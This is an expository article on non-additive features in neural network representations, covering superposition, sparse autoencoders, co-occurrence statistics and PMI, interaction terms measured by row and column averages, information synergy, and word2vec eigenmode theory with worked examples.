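# Non-additive features in neural networks and their origin in co-occurrence statistics

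## Features, addition and co-occurrence

A non-additive feature is a property that a neural network represents for a combination of things, and that cannot be obtained by adding up its representations of the separate things. The name "Starbucks" contains "star" and "bucks", for example, but adding the meanings of those two words does not produce the meaning "coffee chain". Many of the tools researchers use to study the internals of language and image models treat a network's internal state at a given moment as a sum of separate components, an assumption that fails for non-additive features. The training data partly explains where it fails, because some things appear together in text and images far more often than others, and these regularities influence which components a network learns.

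### Activations, features and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer, a language model has a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), called the activation at that layer and position. The activation is a vector, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

A feature is a property of the input that an activation encodes, for instance that the text is a question or that it is about dogs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of two. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes whatever a network discovers before humans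 do. They leaned towards the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted it was slightly circular. The difficulty of defining a feature matters for "Starbucks", where the dispute is whether the network has one feature or a mixture of two.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

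activation ≈ s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₘvₘ

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, which is the same for every input, and sᵢ is the strength of that feature in a given input. In a well-known example, the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if adding one fixed vector changed the gender. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues stress that the strengths themselves are almost certainly complicated functions of the input, and a network may need many layers to compute them.

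In a toy network whose activations have two numbers, the direction for "cat" might be (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" might be (0.6, 0.8). A text with strength 2 for "cat" and strength 1 for "happy" would then have the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Later layers need to recover the strengths from the activation. The simplest method is a linear readout, which multiplies the activation, number by number, with a fixed probe vector and adds up the products. With the "cat" direction itself as the probe, the result is 2.6 instead of 2. The extra 0.6, which researchers call interference, comes from "happy", whose direction is partly aligned with that of "cat". The probe (1, −0.75) removes the interference and gives exactly 2, because its product with the "happy" direction is zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a similar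 pair of features to make the general point that feature directions need not be at right angles to each other. It is enough that each probe is at right angles to the directions of the other features.

Interference is additive. The 0.6 from "happy" would be in the "cat" readout even if the text had no cat in it, whereas a non-additive contribution depends on which features are present together. Interference is easy to mistake for a non-additive feature because in both cases a readout contains something that its own feature did not put there.

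### More features than dimensions

Choosing a better probe no longer works in general once features outnumber dimensions, a condition known as superposition. Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, and uses the same directions as probes. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the correct values. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, each of their readouts falls to 0.5. The arrangement therefore works better when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Spaces with many dimensions can also fit many more features than this example suggests. Only n directions can be at exact right angles to each other in n dimensions, but the number of directions at nearly right angles can grow exponentially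 with n.

Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions a linear decoder needs to recover features when at most k of m possible features are active at a time. They prove that a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and that the number cannot be much smaller. If the decoder can be any procedure, classical results from compressed sensing show that a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. A network can therefore store features as a sum even when a single linear step cannot recover all of them.

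Superposition also makes features hard to find by inspecting an activation one number at a time. A leading tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, write the rebuilt activation in its basic form as b + Dz. The columns of D are the dictionary directions, z is a list of strengths in which nearly every entry is zero, and b is a constant vector. Each entry of z, together with its direction, is called a latent. To find the strengths, the autoencoder applies linear readouts to the original activation, discards negative values and keeps a few of the rest. The rebuilding step uses the formula of the linear representation hypothesis with a constant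 added, so two latents that are active together contribute exactly the sum of what they would contribute separately at the same strengths.

Authors differ on how much the linear representation hypothesis covers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all the features that a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. A single counterexample would refute the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose testing one feature at a time, in a specified model, at a specified layer and over a specified set of inputs.

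They also distinguish between the presence of a feature and its use. A successful linear readout shows that the information is present. To show that the model relies on it, one has to change the activation and check that the output changes in the corresponding way. Neither experiment shows where in the training data the feature came from.

### Counting what occurs with what

Co-occurrence statistics measure how often items appear near each other. For words, the usual method is to count which other words fall within a window around each occurrence of a word, such as four words on either side. The window can also be an entire document. A weakness of raw counts is that "the" occurs near almost every word, so its presence gives little information about any particular neighbour.

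Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(w, c) = log₂( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) )

*Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives a small table of Wikipedia co-occurrence counts for four words and five context words. If we treat these as the only words, there are 11,716 co-occurrences, of which 486 involve "cherry" and 512 involve "pie". If the two words were independent, we would expect them to co-occur 486 × 512 / 11,716, or about 21, times. The table has 442 co-occurrences, which is 20.8 times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of 20.8 is 4.38. The other rows below are calculated in the same way.

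| Pair | Observed count | Expected if independent | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry, pie | 442 | 21.2 | 4.38 |
| strawberry, sugar | 19 | 0.42 | 5.51 |
| cherry, computer | 2 | 207 | −6.7 |

"Strawberry" and "sugar" score higher than "cherry" and "pie" on the basis of 19 occurrences, which illustrates PMI's known bias towards rare items. In a table of this size, two words that each occurred once, next to each other, would score 13.5. Negative values are also unreliable unless the body of text is enormous, and many researchers replace them with zero.

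Rearranging the definition of PMI gives log P(w, c) = log P(w) + log P(c) + PMI(w, c). Each word contributes its own term to the log probability, and PMI is the part that depends on the pair. A high PMI does not imply that a pair has a non-additive meaning. A cherry pie is a pie with cherries in it, however often the two words occur together. "Starbucks" is different because of the words that occur around the whole name. Presumably "latte" appears near it far more often than one would guess from the neighbours of "star" and the neighbours of "bucks". Detecting this requires counting how often "star", "bucks" and "latte" occur together, which a table of pairs of single words does not record.

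### What a network can do with "Starbucks"

A network could represent "Starbucks" by adding its representations of "star" and "bucks", by using a separate direction for the brand instead, or by adding a brand direction to the sum. We can write all three as a constant, plus a contribution from "star", plus a contribution from "bucks", plus a remainder. The remainder is zero if the network only adds the parts and nonzero in the other two cases, so a nonzero remainder alone doesn't show whether the brand direction replaces the parts or is added to them. Defining the best separate contributions of the parts precisely requires a formal definition of an interaction term.

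None of these options contradicts the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues remark that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. If the features include "the Starbucks brand", the activation is again a weighted sum, with one more term. Only the narrower claim of additive composition fails, namely that the representation of a combination equals a constant plus one contribution from each part. Koromilas and colleagues, who use the example with "star" and "coffee" as the parts, see a drawback in both ways a sparse autoencoder can represent the brand. If it gives the brand its own latent, the link to the parts is lost. If it uses the latents for the parts, it cannot distinguish the brand from a text that happens to mention both.

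Researchers working on word vectors faced the same choice earlier. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) observed that the meanings of "Boston Globe" and "Air Canada" are not natural combinations of the meanings of their words. They used co-occurrence counts to choose which phrases should have their own vectors. Their score takes the number of times two words occur side by side, subtracts a small discount, and divides by the product of the two words' separate counts. The discount keeps too many phrases made of very rare words from being selected. Without it, the score is PMI without the logarithm, up to a constant factor. "New York Times" becomes a single token, while "this is" stays as two. For other phrases, adding word vectors works well enough. For example, the vector for "Volga River" is close to the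 sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river". Their explanation is that a word vector behaves like a set of log probabilities for the surrounding words, so adding two vectors multiplies the probabilities and favours contexts that suit both words.

*The Sum of Its Parts* (2015) describes a model that can compute a phrase's vector either by averaging the vectors of its words or by encoding the phrase's own co-occurrence counts. Where the two vectors differ, the average leaves out something about how people use the phrase.

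A network has a computational reason to keep more than the sum. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares two ways to represent coloured shapes, one with a unit for every pair, such as "red circle", and one with separate units for colours and shapes. Four colours and four shapes require 16 pair units but only 8 separate units, and the gap widens quickly as the lists grow. However, a linear readout of the separate units cannot respond to black circles and white triangles without also responding to black triangles or white circles. It adds a score for the colour to a score for the shape, so the scores of a black circle and a white triangle have the same total as those of a black triangle and a white circle. Both totals contain black, white, circle and triangle once each, so no choice of scores can make both members of one pair high and both members of the other low. With a unit for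 every pair, the readout can simply give high scores to "black circle" and "white triangle" and low scores to the other two.

Olah uses the same example to warn that a linear probe for "red" would succeed even on the code that has only pair units. The probe could simply add up the units for all red things, although nothing in that code corresponds to redness itself. Similarly, finding "star" with a probe in the activation for "Starbucks" does not prove that the network built the name from its parts.

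Word order raises a related difficulty. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that adding the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 gives the same result as adding those for 2, 7 and 1. One remedy is to treat "1 in second place" as a separate feature, but this produces a very long list of features with no visible relation between them. They favour tensor products, which multiply every number in an item's vector by every number in its position's vector. The sequence is then represented by the sum of the resulting tables. This sum is additive over item-position pairs, but each pair's table is a product of its item and position vectors. Whether a representation is additive therefore depends on what one counts as its parts.

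### Three meanings of "emergent"

A feature that belongs to "Starbucks" but to neither "star" nor "bucks" is emergent in the sense that the whole has it and no part supplies it alone. Other authors use the word for something that appears suddenly during training. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, set that usage aside and call a representation emergent when the task does not require it, or more exactly when no simple function can recover it from the network's output. By this definition, a representation of sentiment is not emergent in a network whose task is to judge the sentiment of a text.

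A feature can be emergent in one of these senses but not in another. A network might learn its brand direction slowly, over many examples, and the direction would still carry something that the parts lack. If the task were to tag company names, the network would need the brand direction, so it would not be emergent in Li and colleagues' sense, though it would still be absent from "star" and "bucks". "Non-additive" is the safer word because it applies regardless of how training proceeds or what the task requires.

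Li and colleagues add the condition that a representation counts as learned only if no equally simple function can extract it directly from the input. Their cautionary example is tables of word co-occurrence, which contain a rough linear model of gender, countries and their capitals, and much else before any network is trained on them. The condition does not apply directly to language models, which receive running text rather than tables of counts. Even so, some of the structure that researchers find inside a trained network may already have been present in the statistics of the text.

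## Measuring what addition leaves out

For "Starbucks" alone, the split between the contributions of the parts and the remainder is arbitrary, since any amount could be moved between them. Other combinations determine the split, because "star" must make the same contribution wherever it occurs. Researchers arrange the combinations in a table, calculate the contributions from row and column averages, and call what is left in each cell the interaction term.

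### Row and column averages

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, apply this to words that belong to more than one grammatical class, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. For each word i (the item) and class c, they average a model's activations over many sentences. This gives a cell mean M(i, c), which they write as

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the mean of all the cells. The item effect α(i) is the mean of the word's row minus μ, and the class effect β(c) is the mean of the class's column minus μ. The interaction γ(i, c) is what remains of the cell's value after subtracting μ and both effects. If every cell is weighted equally, these choices of μ, α and β minimize the sum of the squared interactions.

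Each term is a vector, but the calculation applies to each coordinate separately. Suppose a coordinate is 0 when neither of two parts is present, 1 when only one is, and 5 when both are.

| | Second part absent | Second part present | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part absent | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First part present | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Column average | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 |

The mean is 1.75, and each part has an effect of +1.25 when present and −1.25 when absent. Addition predicts 1.75 + 1.25 + 1.25 = 4.25 with both parts present, which leaves an interaction of 0.75. With neither part, it predicts −0.75, which also leaves 0.75. With only one part, it predicts 1.75, which leaves −0.75. The variance of the four values is 1.25² + 1.25² + 0.75² = 3.69, of which the interaction accounts for 0.56, or about 15%.

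Under this convention, even the cell with neither part has an interaction. One could also start from that cell, expect 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for both parts, and assign the whole surplus of 3 to the combination. In a two-by-two table, the surplus (here 5 − 1 − 1 + 0) is always four times the interaction under the first convention, so the two conventions agree on whether there is an interaction but not on its size or on which cells contain it.

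The rows and columns of γ each sum to zero, so in a two-by-two table γ has only one free number per coordinate. Houghton and colleagues also built an artificial language with 60 word forms and 4 classes, in which the interaction can vary in up to (60 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 177 independent directions.

### Three factors

The extension to more factors is known as functional analysis of variance. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, use it on prompts with three months A, B and C, where the model has to find the month that is as far after C as B is after A. They write the activation at the last token as

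φ(A, B, C) = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

The term h_AB is the activation averaged over all values of C, minus μ, h_A and h_B. The three-way term h_ABC is the activation minus all the other terms. The gap between A and B can only affect terms that involve both months. For any given A, each possible gap occurs exactly once as B runs through the year, so averaging over B removes the gap's effect from h_A.

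Each term also averages to zero over any of its own factors, which makes different terms orthogonal. For example, h_A does not change with B, while h_AB averages to zero over B, so their average dot product is zero. The squared lengths of the terms therefore add up to the total variance, and each term has a definite share of it. But the method needs a prompt for every combination of values. Three months require 12³ = 1,728 prompts, and each further month multiplies that by twelve.

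### Scale, factors and sampling

The values 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an interaction of 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. Taking logarithms removes it, because log 6 = log 2 + log 3 and log 1 = 0. The interaction in the worked example can also be removed. Replacing each value x with log₂(1 + 3x) turns 0, 1, 1, 5 into 0, 2, 2, 4, which is additive.

*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule from measurement theory that an order-preserving transformation can remove an interaction if the lines on the interaction's graph do not cross. In a two-by-two table, this means that each part changes the value in the same direction whether or not the other is present. No such transformation can remove the interaction in the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0, because the first part raises the value when the second is absent and lowers it when the second is present.

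In genetics, the choice of scale can determine whether an interaction appears. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, found a significant interaction between sex and a genetic score for height in about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹). The interaction was no longer significant when they used the logarithm of height (p = 0.09). A variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to men, who are taller on average. Across 32 traits, taking logarithms eliminated 23% of the significant interactions between genetic scores and sex, and some power transformation eliminated 46%.

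Raw coordinates are a natural scale for activations, because a linear readout of an additive activation is also additive. Multiplying a coordinate by a constant cannot create or remove an interaction, but it changes the interaction's share of the total. Houghton and colleagues divide every coordinate by its standard deviation, because a few coordinates with very large variance would otherwise dominate the result.

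The choice of scale is harder for a model's outputs, which one can measure as probabilities or as the unbounded scores behind them. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the same problem for people's yes-or-no answers. Under the usual logistic conversion, scores of 0, 2, 2 and 4 become probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. The scores are additive, but the probabilities have a surplus of −0.28 because the same increase in score raises a probability less when it is already close to 1.

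Whether an interaction appears depends on the choice of factors as much as on the scale. *The marginality principle revisited* recounts an example by the statistician Dennis Lindley, in which a yield is 3 when the second of two factors is off and 5 when it is on, regardless of the first, so there is no interaction. If the second factor is replaced with "the two original factors differ", the rows of the table become 3, 5 and 5, 3, and the only effect left is an interaction. Lindley was replying to Nelder, who answered that such recodings are mathematically well defined but may make no practical sense. That answer is reasonable for a field trial, where the experimenter chooses the treatments, but less reassuring for a neural network, where nobody knows in advance which parts the network uses.

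The share of variance that the best additive fit leaves unexplained also depends on how often each combination occurs in the sample. Suppose the two parts in the worked example are both present in 45% of cases, both absent in 45%, and each present alone in 5%. The four values are the same as before, but the unexplained share falls from 15% to about 3.5% because the combinations that addition predicts badly are now rare. If one of the four combinations never occurs, an additive formula fits the other three exactly, so the interaction cannot be measured.

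Plain row and column averages are worse in this situation because they can produce an interaction where none exists. With the additive values 0, 1, 1, 2 and the same unequal frequencies, each part seems to have an effect of ±0.9, because its average includes the effect of the other part, which usually accompanies it. The prediction for both parts together is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. The actual value is 2, so the averages give a spurious interaction of −0.8. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) derives the same kind of false interaction for a sum of two correlated normal variables. Other definitions avoid it, but *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains that their terms are only hierarchically orthogonal. This means that an interaction is orthogonal to the effects of its own parts, but those effects can be correlated with each other, so the variance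 no longer divides into separate shares.

A balanced grid of prompts solves this problem, though a few unusual cells can still dominate the measurement. Arora and colleagues found that at one layer the vectors h_AB had an average length of 7.4 when A and B were the same month, and between 2.3 and 5.9 otherwise. They therefore excluded prompts with repeated months from their main results.

### Noise and split halves

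A cell mean is an average over a limited number of sentences, so it contains some error. Much of that error ends up in the interaction, which is whatever the other terms do not explain. Squaring the interaction to measure its size makes negative errors positive, so they cannot cancel the others. A perfectly additive table therefore appears to have an interaction, which looks larger the more the activations vary from sentence to sentence.

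Houghton and colleagues avoid this by dividing the sentences for each cell into two halves and decomposing each half separately. Instead of squaring one estimate of the interaction, they take the dot product of the two. If the errors in the two halves are e₁ and e₂, the result is

(γ + e₁) · (γ + e₂) = γ · γ + γ · e₂ + e₁ · γ + e₁ · e₂

The errors are independent and average to zero, so the last three terms also average to zero, leaving the true squared length. For example, if the true interaction in a coordinate is zero and the errors are 0.3 and −0.2, the squares are 0.09 and 0.04, while the product is −0.06. Over many coordinates, the squares add up while the products tend to cancel.

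The method was tested on artificial representations with known interactions. When the interaction made up 10% of the structure and the variance across contexts was fifty times the variance between words and classes, the median estimate of its share was 10.01%. When there was no interaction, the method detected one in about 6% of runs, close to the 5% expected by chance.

Splitting the data removes only errors that differ between the halves. If "walk" tends to occur in longer sentences as a noun than as a verb, both halves will contain that difference, and a researcher has to rule it out separately.

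### Non-additive, unreadable and multi-dimensional

A non-additive feature can occupy a single dimension and be easy to read with a linear probe. Suppose the activation is (0, 0, 0) for neither part, (1, 0, 0) for "star", (0, 1, 0) for "bucks" and (1, 1, 1) for both. The representation is non-additive in its parts because there is a surplus of (0, 0, 1). That surplus gives the brand its own direction, which the probe (0, 0, 1) reads perfectly. Houghton and colleagues found something similar in language models. After they removed the class direction that all words share, a linear probe could distinguish noun from verb uses of a word.

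If we delete the third coordinate, the representation becomes purely additive. No linear probe can then detect "exactly one part is present", for the same reason that Olah's separate units could not pick out black circles and white triangles. A nonlinear readout could still recover this property from the activation, even though there is no interaction term. A linear probe can still detect "both parts are present" by adding the two coordinates and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. A successful linear probe for a combination is therefore not evidence that the network represents anything beyond the parts.

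The number of dimensions a feature needs is separate from whether it involves an interaction. A network that places the twelve months evenly around a circle needs two coordinates, because on any single axis some months that are far apart on the circle are close together. But the month is a single factor, so there is no interaction. A linear probe can read both coordinates, and it can also single out March, since a straight line can separate one of the twelve points from the rest. Conversely, the interaction in a two-by-two table never needs more than one dimension, because its four vectors are all γ or −γ.

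### Synergy

Information theory has its own measure of what the parts lack. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Partial information decomposition, which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend for testing claims of emergence, divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four amounts:

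I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information about a target is available from either of two sources, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, give the example of two fair coins and a target that records whether they show different faces. Neither coin alone provides any information about the target, but the two together determine it. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) notes that the synergy is 1 bit, while the redundant information and the information unique to each coin are zero.

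Most cases are less clear, because mutual information gives only three equations for the four unknowns. It determines synergy minus redundancy, but neither one separately. If the target is instead whether both coins show heads, each coin carries 0.311 bits about it and the two together carry 0.811, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that independent sources cannot be redundant, which makes the synergy 0.189 bits. A common alternative sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' information, here 0.311 bits, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. Gottwald and Braun reject the subtraction because, they argue, a source's contribution depends on whether one observes it before or after the other.

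Synergy is a number of bits about a chosen target, whereas an interaction term is a vector that one can remove from an activation. For the same table, one can be zero when the other is not. Suppose each part is present half the time, independently of the other, and the target is the value in the cell. For the additive values 0, 1, 1, 2, the parts together carry 1.5 bits and each alone carries 0.5, so the synergy is at least 0.5 bits although the interaction is zero. The values 0, 1, 1, 5 have the same synergy, because mutual information depends on which values are equal, not how far apart they are. For 1, 2, 3, 6, the parts together carry 2 bits and each alone carries 1. If independent parts cannot be redundant, the synergy is zero, although the raw values interact. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge a similar mismatch in a study of people working with AI, where they find synergy even though the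 underlying model of ability and difficulty is additive.

The sources can also be parts of the model rather than parts of the input. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measures synergy between pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, while a model generates 100 tokens. High synergy between heads does not show whether the model represents "Starbucks" as more than "star" and "bucks". Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, and that a part of a language model could be a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

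On one definition, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes of its task. One practical test takes the information that a summary of the system carries about its own future and subtracts the information that each part carries about that future. A positive score is sufficient for emergence but not necessary, because the test subtracts information shared by several parts once for each of them. *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) applied a version that partly corrects for this to a network with 500 units, and the score was negative throughout training. The paper interpreted only the changes in the score, which fell at first and then rose as the network learned how its input changed over time.

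## From word counts to embedding geometry

Word embeddings give each word in a vocabulary a single vector. They are the simplest case in which researchers can calculate what a model learns from counts of word pairs. These counts determine whether the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" have an interaction term. If they have none, king − man + woman equals queen exactly, and the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

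### The matrix behind word2vec

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns word embeddings by distinguishing pairs of words that occur near each other from pairs drawn at random. Training raises the dot product of two words' vectors if the words co-occur more often than chance, and lowers it if they co-occur less often. With unlimited dimensions, each dot product would equal the pair's PMI. Real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, so they can only approximate the PMI values, and for years it was unclear which approximation they learn.

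Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this problem for a slightly simplified version of word2vec. Its target is a matrix M*, which has one entry for each pair of words:

M*(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

The numerator is the pair's actual probability minus its probability if the words were independent, and the denominator is the average of those two probabilities. If a pair occurs 1.5 times as often as chance, M* is 0.4 and PMI (here with natural logarithms) is 0.405. PMI = M* + M*³/12 + …, so the two measures are close unless the association is strong. "Cherry" and "pie" co-occur 20.8 times as often as chance in the earlier table, which gives a PMI of 3.03 but an M* of only 1.82. For a pair that never co-occurs, PMI is minus infinity and M* is −2.

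Like any symmetric matrix, M* is a sum of simple patterns called eigenmodes. Mode k consists of a number φₖ(i) for every word i and an overall strength λₖ, the eigenvalue. The squares of the numbers in a mode add up to 1, different modes are orthogonal, and together they rebuild the matrix:

M*(i, j) = λ₁φ₁(i)φ₁(j) + λ₂φ₂(i)φ₂(j) + …

A mode with large positive numbers for words about government, for example, raises M* for all pairs of such words at once. Karkada and colleagues prove that the best embedding with d dimensions keeps the d modes with the largest eigenvalues. Up to a rotation of the whole space, the vector for word i is

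w(i) = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

Each coordinate contains the square root of an eigenvalue, so multiplying the matching coordinates of two words gives the full eigenvalue. For example, √λ₁ φ₁(i) times √λ₁ φ₁(j) is λ₁ φ₁(i) φ₁(j), the first term of the sum above. The dot product of two words' vectors is therefore the sum of the first d terms. No other d-dimensional embedding has dot products closer to M* in squared error. The formula requires the top d eigenvalues to be positive, which is easy to satisfy. In a table of 10,000 words from Wikipedia, 4,795 eigenvalues were nonnegative, and the embedding had only 200 dimensions.

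The proof depends on three simplifications. It replaces word2vec's loss function with a polynomial approximation, uses the same vector for a word as centre and as neighbour, and weights the pairs so that every cell of the matrix counts equally. These changes appear to matter little in practice. After training on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies and the simplified version completed 65.1%. Vectors calculated directly from the modes of M*, without training, completed 66.3%. The same calculation with PMI completed 8.4%, because the huge negative values of pairs that rarely co-occur dominate the fit.

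### Strong modes first

The eigenvalues also determine the order in which the modes appear during training. If the vectors start out small and random, their component along a mode grows at a rate proportional to both its current size and the mode's eigenvalue. Its squared size therefore grows at first like e^(λt), where t is training time, and levels off as it approaches λ. It reaches half of its final value at about

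t = (1/λ) ln(λ/ε)

where ε is its squared size at the start. Stopping early has much the same effect as having fewer dimensions, since in both cases the weak modes are missing.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the same S-shaped growth in 2014 for two-layer linear networks trained to map inputs to outputs. Their solution required uncorrelated inputs and starting weights already aligned with the target. Karkada and colleagues need neither condition, but their derivation for random starting weights applies in the limit of very small weights, and they leave a rigorous proof to future work. The order in which modes are learned also depends on the loss function. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that a suitably weighted squared error makes the network learn all the modes at the same time.

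In the embedding learned from Wikipedia, the three strongest components correspond to biography, government and geography, while the hundredth has no recognisable topic. Grammatical relations do not have components of their own. The difference between "went" and "going", for instance, is concentrated in a few strong components, several of them related to history or change over time. The many weak components mostly add noise, so adding dimensions makes such a relation clearer at first and then less clear.

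### King, queen, man and woman

A small example with invented numbers shows how the number of dimensions can hide an interaction. Let s be +1 for the royal words "king" and "queen" and −1 for "man" and "woman". Let g be +1 for "king" and "man" and −1 for "queen" and "woman". Suppose the matrix for these four words is

M(i, j) = 0.4 s(i)s(j) + 0.2 g(i)g(j) + 0.05 s(i)g(i)s(j)g(j)

| | king | queen | man | woman |
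|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| queen | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 | −0.25 |
| man | −0.25 | −0.55 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| woman | −0.55 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The lists s, g and sg are orthogonal, so they are the modes of this matrix. Each has four entries of +1 or −1, so the eigenvalues are four times the coefficients, or 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Applying the theorem to this small matrix alone gives the following vectors.

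| | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.632 | 0.447 | 0.224 |
| queen | 0.632 | −0.447 | −0.224 |
| man | −0.632 | 0.447 | −0.224 |
| woman | −0.632 | −0.447 | 0.224 |

The third column is the interaction term, because no sum of a royalty effect and a gender effect can produce its pattern of signs. King − man + woman is (0.632, −0.447, 0.671), which matches "queen" in the first two coordinates but differs from it by 0.894 in the third. An embedding with two dimensions drops the third column, so the parallelogram becomes exact even though the counts have not changed. An embedding with three dimensions also looks additive for much of its training. If each mode starts with a squared size of 0.0001, the first two are half learned at times 6 and 11, and the third only at 38.

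The usual analogy test would not detect this interaction. In three dimensions, the word nearest to king − man + woman is still "queen", at a distance of 0.894, compared with 1.0 for "king". Many versions of the test also exclude the three words in the question, which in this example leaves "queen" as the only possible answer. Karkada and colleagues similarly found that as they added dimensions to real embeddings, the predicted vector pointed less towards the correct word, but accuracy often stayed high because the other words had also moved further away.

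### Independent attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain when the third mode should be absent. In their model, a word is a list of binary attributes such as royal or not, and each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by its own factor. With two attributes whose values are equally common, this could be

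P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) = (1 + 0.4 s(i)s(j)) × (1 + 0.2 g(i)g(j))

Multiplying out the brackets produces the term 0.08 s(i)g(i)s(j)g(j), so the raw ratio has an interaction mode even though the attributes act independently. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute, so PMI has no interaction mode, just as the logarithm removed the interaction from the values 1, 2, 3 and 6. M*, which is close to PMI, has an interaction mode with a coefficient of only about 0.004. The coefficient of 0.05 in the four-word example is more than ten times as large, and would require the effect of royalty on a word's neighbours to depend on the word's gender.

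If the attributes are independent, PMI gives exact parallelograms however strong each attribute is. The raw ratio gives nearly exact ones only if the effects are weak and similar in strength and the embedding has few enough dimensions to exclude the interaction modes. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings based on PMI completed more analogies than those based on the raw ratio, and that their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added.

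The model assumes that every combination of attributes corresponds to a word, which is false. To test whether this matters, Korchinski and colleagues simulated a vocabulary with 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts. Analogies still worked well when the embeddings had 12 or more dimensions.

Earlier researchers also found that parallelograms remain after deleting the co-occurrences of the pairs that seem to define them, such as "king" with "queen". Korchinski and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy when they did the same with Wikipedia counts. In a model with 8 attributes, each word has one counterpart of the opposite gender among 256 words, so the deletion changes only one entry in each row of the matrix. The gender direction mostly reflects how male and female words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary.

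Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not fit words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that apply only to some words. For example, the distinction between flowers and trees applies to plants but not to fish.

### Taxonomies

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extended the theory to attributes of this kind. The paper used WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, for example "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". The average M* of two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them. The theory assumes that M* depends only on this number and that each general word has exactly two more specific words directly below it.

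The main example is a hierarchy with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The fitted curve for M* is 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance), and one can calculate the four strongest modes from it.

| Mode | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words, with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| "Flower" against "tree" | 1.80 |
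| "Bird" against "fish" | 1.80 |

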